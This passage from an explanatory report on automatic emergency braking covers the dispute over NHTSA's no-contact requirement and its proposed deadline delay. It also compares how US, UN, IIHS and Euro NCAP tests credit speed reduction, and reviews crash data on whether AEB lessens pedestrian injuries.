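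The Alliance also thought it unfair to use recalls to deal with needless braking. It compared the problem to early airbags, which injured some occupants because the original standard required them to inflate so forcefully. NHTSA rejected the comparison because no test requires a car to brake needlessly, so needless braking would be a design error that the carmaker could correct. NHTSA is right about the wording of the standard, but a designer who makes the software more sensitive in order to pass may get more of both necessary and needless braking. This trade-off is not fixed, since the final version of Li Auto's learned systems scored better on both than the company's rule-based AEB.

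### A later deadline

The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the refusal "a disastrous decision", according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's account of the dispute. In January 2025 the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month so that the new administration could re-examine the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

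On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In 2024 the agency had cited the pace of progress as a reason to keep the 2029 date.

NHTSA mentions no change to the no-contact requirement in its announcement. It describes new dates, clearer tolerances for test speeds, and a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own faults. But it also asks for comments and data on practicability, needless braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which were the carmakers' reasons for opposing the requirement. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final version.

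Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and urges the agency not to weaken the provisions under review. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply. But a two-year delay would lose fewer than twice the estimated 362 lives, because that estimate assumes that every vehicle on the road meets the standard, and new cars replace old ones slowly.

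### Tests that give credit for slowing down

UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other markets, requires a passenger car approaching a stationary car at up to 40 km/h to avoid hitting it. Above that speed, the regulation sets a maximum collision speed, which rises with the approach speed.

These limits closely match what a simple AEB can do if it always starts full braking at the same TTC. If that TTC is just long enough to stop from 40 km/h, the braking formula gives

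collision speed = √(v0 × (v0 − 40))

with both speeds in km/h.

| Approach speed | Collision speed from the formula | Maximum under the regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 22 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 55 km/h | 29 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |

With brakes that work instantly at 9 m/s², that TTC is 0.62 seconds. A carmaker can therefore meet the UN limits with braking that starts much later than the US standard requires at 80 km/h, but a car approaching at 60 km/h would still hit people at 35 km/h. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee the same performance with an ordinary driver, since the production cars in the Joint Research Centre's track tests sometimes failed within the regulation's limits.

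IIHS has always given credit for speed removed before impact. The low standard in the carmakers' 2016 pledge came from the institute's original test, in which meeting that standard earned an "advanced" rating. That test was run at no more than 25 mph. According to NHTSA, most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above that speed, so the test's graded scores showed little about those crashes. In 2024, IIHS replaced it with a higher-speed test that also uses a dummy motorcycle and a semitrailer. The new test still awards points for the average speed removed before impact.

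Euro NCAP has used both methods within one test. Under its pedestrian rules before the 2026 protocols, a car tested at 40 km/h or less earned points in proportion to how much it slowed down. In faster tests, it earned full points for slowing by at least 20 km/h and none otherwise. A car that slowed from 60 to 40 km/h therefore scored the same as one that stopped, although a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h has a 21% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury on the averaged German curve.

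The same 10 km/h impact gets very different results under these schemes:

| | Approach at 40 km/h | Approach at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US standard | Fail | Fail |
| UN Regulation 152, stationary car | Fail | Pass (limit 25 km/h) |
| Euro NCAP's earlier pedestrian test | 75% of points | Full points |
| IIHS, dummy car | Meets the "advanced" level of the original test | Credit for 40 km/h removed in the 2024 test |
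| Reduction in a pedestrian's MAIS 3+ risk | 86% | 92% |

The last row compares the impact with a car that does not brake at all. It shows how much benefit a pass/fail rule can ignore, but the other scores don't track injury risk exactly either. A score proportional to speed removed gives too little credit to a partial success:

| Collision speed from an approach at 40 km/h | Pass/fail score | Score by speed removed | Reduction in MAIS 3+ risk |
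| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 0% | 25% | 46% |
| 20 km/h | 0% | 50% | 72% |
| 10 km/h | 0% | 75% | 86% |
| Avoided | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last 10 km/h earns a quarter of the points but removes only 14% of the risk. It matters much more if the measure includes minor injuries. NHTSA puts the risk of minor injury at 75% even below 8 km/h, so most of those injuries are prevented only if the car doesn't touch the person at all. Regulators therefore have good reason to give partial credit if they care mainly about deaths and serious injuries, but they have a reason to insist on avoidance if they give substantial weight to minor injuries.

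A rule that gives no partial credit can also distort vehicle design. Once a carmaker concludes that a model cannot stop in time in a particular test, it gets no credit for reducing the impact speed from 30 km/h to 10 km/h. This is less of a problem in a legal standard than in a consumer rating, because a carmaker cannot legally sell a vehicle that fails the standard.

American consumer ratings also keep braking separate from the design of the car's front. NHTSA added pedestrian AEB to its rating programme from the 2026 model year. In September 2026 it published the first results of a separate pass/fail test in which laboratories fire dummy heads and legs at the car. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. A buyer can look up both results but cannot tell from them whether good brakes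 make up for a hard bonnet. Lübbe's combined casualty cost was designed to show this.

### Whether injuries fall on real roads

Records of real crashes can show whether AEB makes the remaining collisions less harmful, provided they include injuries. Cicchino's comparison of police-reported crashes in 22 US states, described earlier for its finding on rear impacts, does include them. The last column below is the remaining injury crashes divided by all remaining crashes.

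| System | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries | Change in the share of remaining crashes with injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning only | 27% | 20% | +10% |
| AEB at low speeds only | 43% | 45% | −4% |
| Warning and AEB | 50% | 56% | −12% |

The remaining crashes were about 12% less likely to injure someone when cars had a warning and AEB, but about 10% more likely to when they had only a warning. This would be expected if both systems prevent many mild crashes, leaving the remaining ones more severe on average, but only AEB also slows the car when the driver fails to react. The differences are small, and each is calculated from two uncertain estimates.

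Insurance records do not show the same gain. The simplest Mazda bundle with AEB, described earlier, reduced injury claims by less than damage claims.

A 12% improvement is modest compared with the simulated results, in which the remaining collisions were sometimes less than a quarter as dangerous as before. This is partly because the police data count any injury. A driver who has a sore neck instead of a broken leg is still recorded as injured, so the data do not show the largest reductions in severity. AEB also did not activate in many of the remaining real crashes, and simulations with perfect sensors include no such crashes.

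The Swedish study by Rizzi and colleagues, described earlier, used a finer measure, the risk of permanent medical impairment. The mean risk was 44% lower for pedestrians hit by cars with AEB, which is the most direct evidence that AEB makes real pedestrian collisions less harmful.

The 44% covers only injured survivors, so it misses every collision that AEB prevented and may understate the effect among people who were hit. If AEB mainly prevents mild collisions, the people who are still hit will have worse injuries on average. Someone whom AEB saves from death may enter the sample with a severe injury, while someone hit so gently that they are unhurt is left out. All three effects raise the average risk for cars with AEB, yet that risk was still much lower than for cars without it. Differences between the cars could instead make AEB look more effective than it is, for example if the cars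 with AEB also had softer fronts. Choosing similar cars reduces this bias but can't rule it out.

To estimate the total benefit, an evaluator would have to combine the lower risk per injured person with the reduction in crashes. IIHS estimated in 2022 that AEB reduces pedestrian crashes in the US by 25% to 27%, according to NHTSA. If both effects applied to the same population, the expected number of permanent impairments would fall by 59% (1 − 0.73 × 0.56). The figures come from different countries and different roads, so this calculation only illustrates how much of the benefit is left out when either figure is reported alone.

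The largest gap in the field evidence for pedestrians is darkness, as the same IIHS research found no evidence that AEB reduced crashes in the dark on roads without street lighting. This matters more for deaths than for injuries, because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the US happen in the dark, compared with about half of pedestrian injuries. If a system prevented half of the collisions in daylight and none in the dark, it would prevent about 25% of pedestrian injuries, close to the overall reduction in crashes that IIHS found, but only about 12% of deaths. The cars in that research are several years old, and IIHS has since added night-time runs to its pedestrian test. But AEB still performed poorly in low light in the government's preliminary results for 2025 models, so it may help least in the crashes most likely to kill pedestrians.
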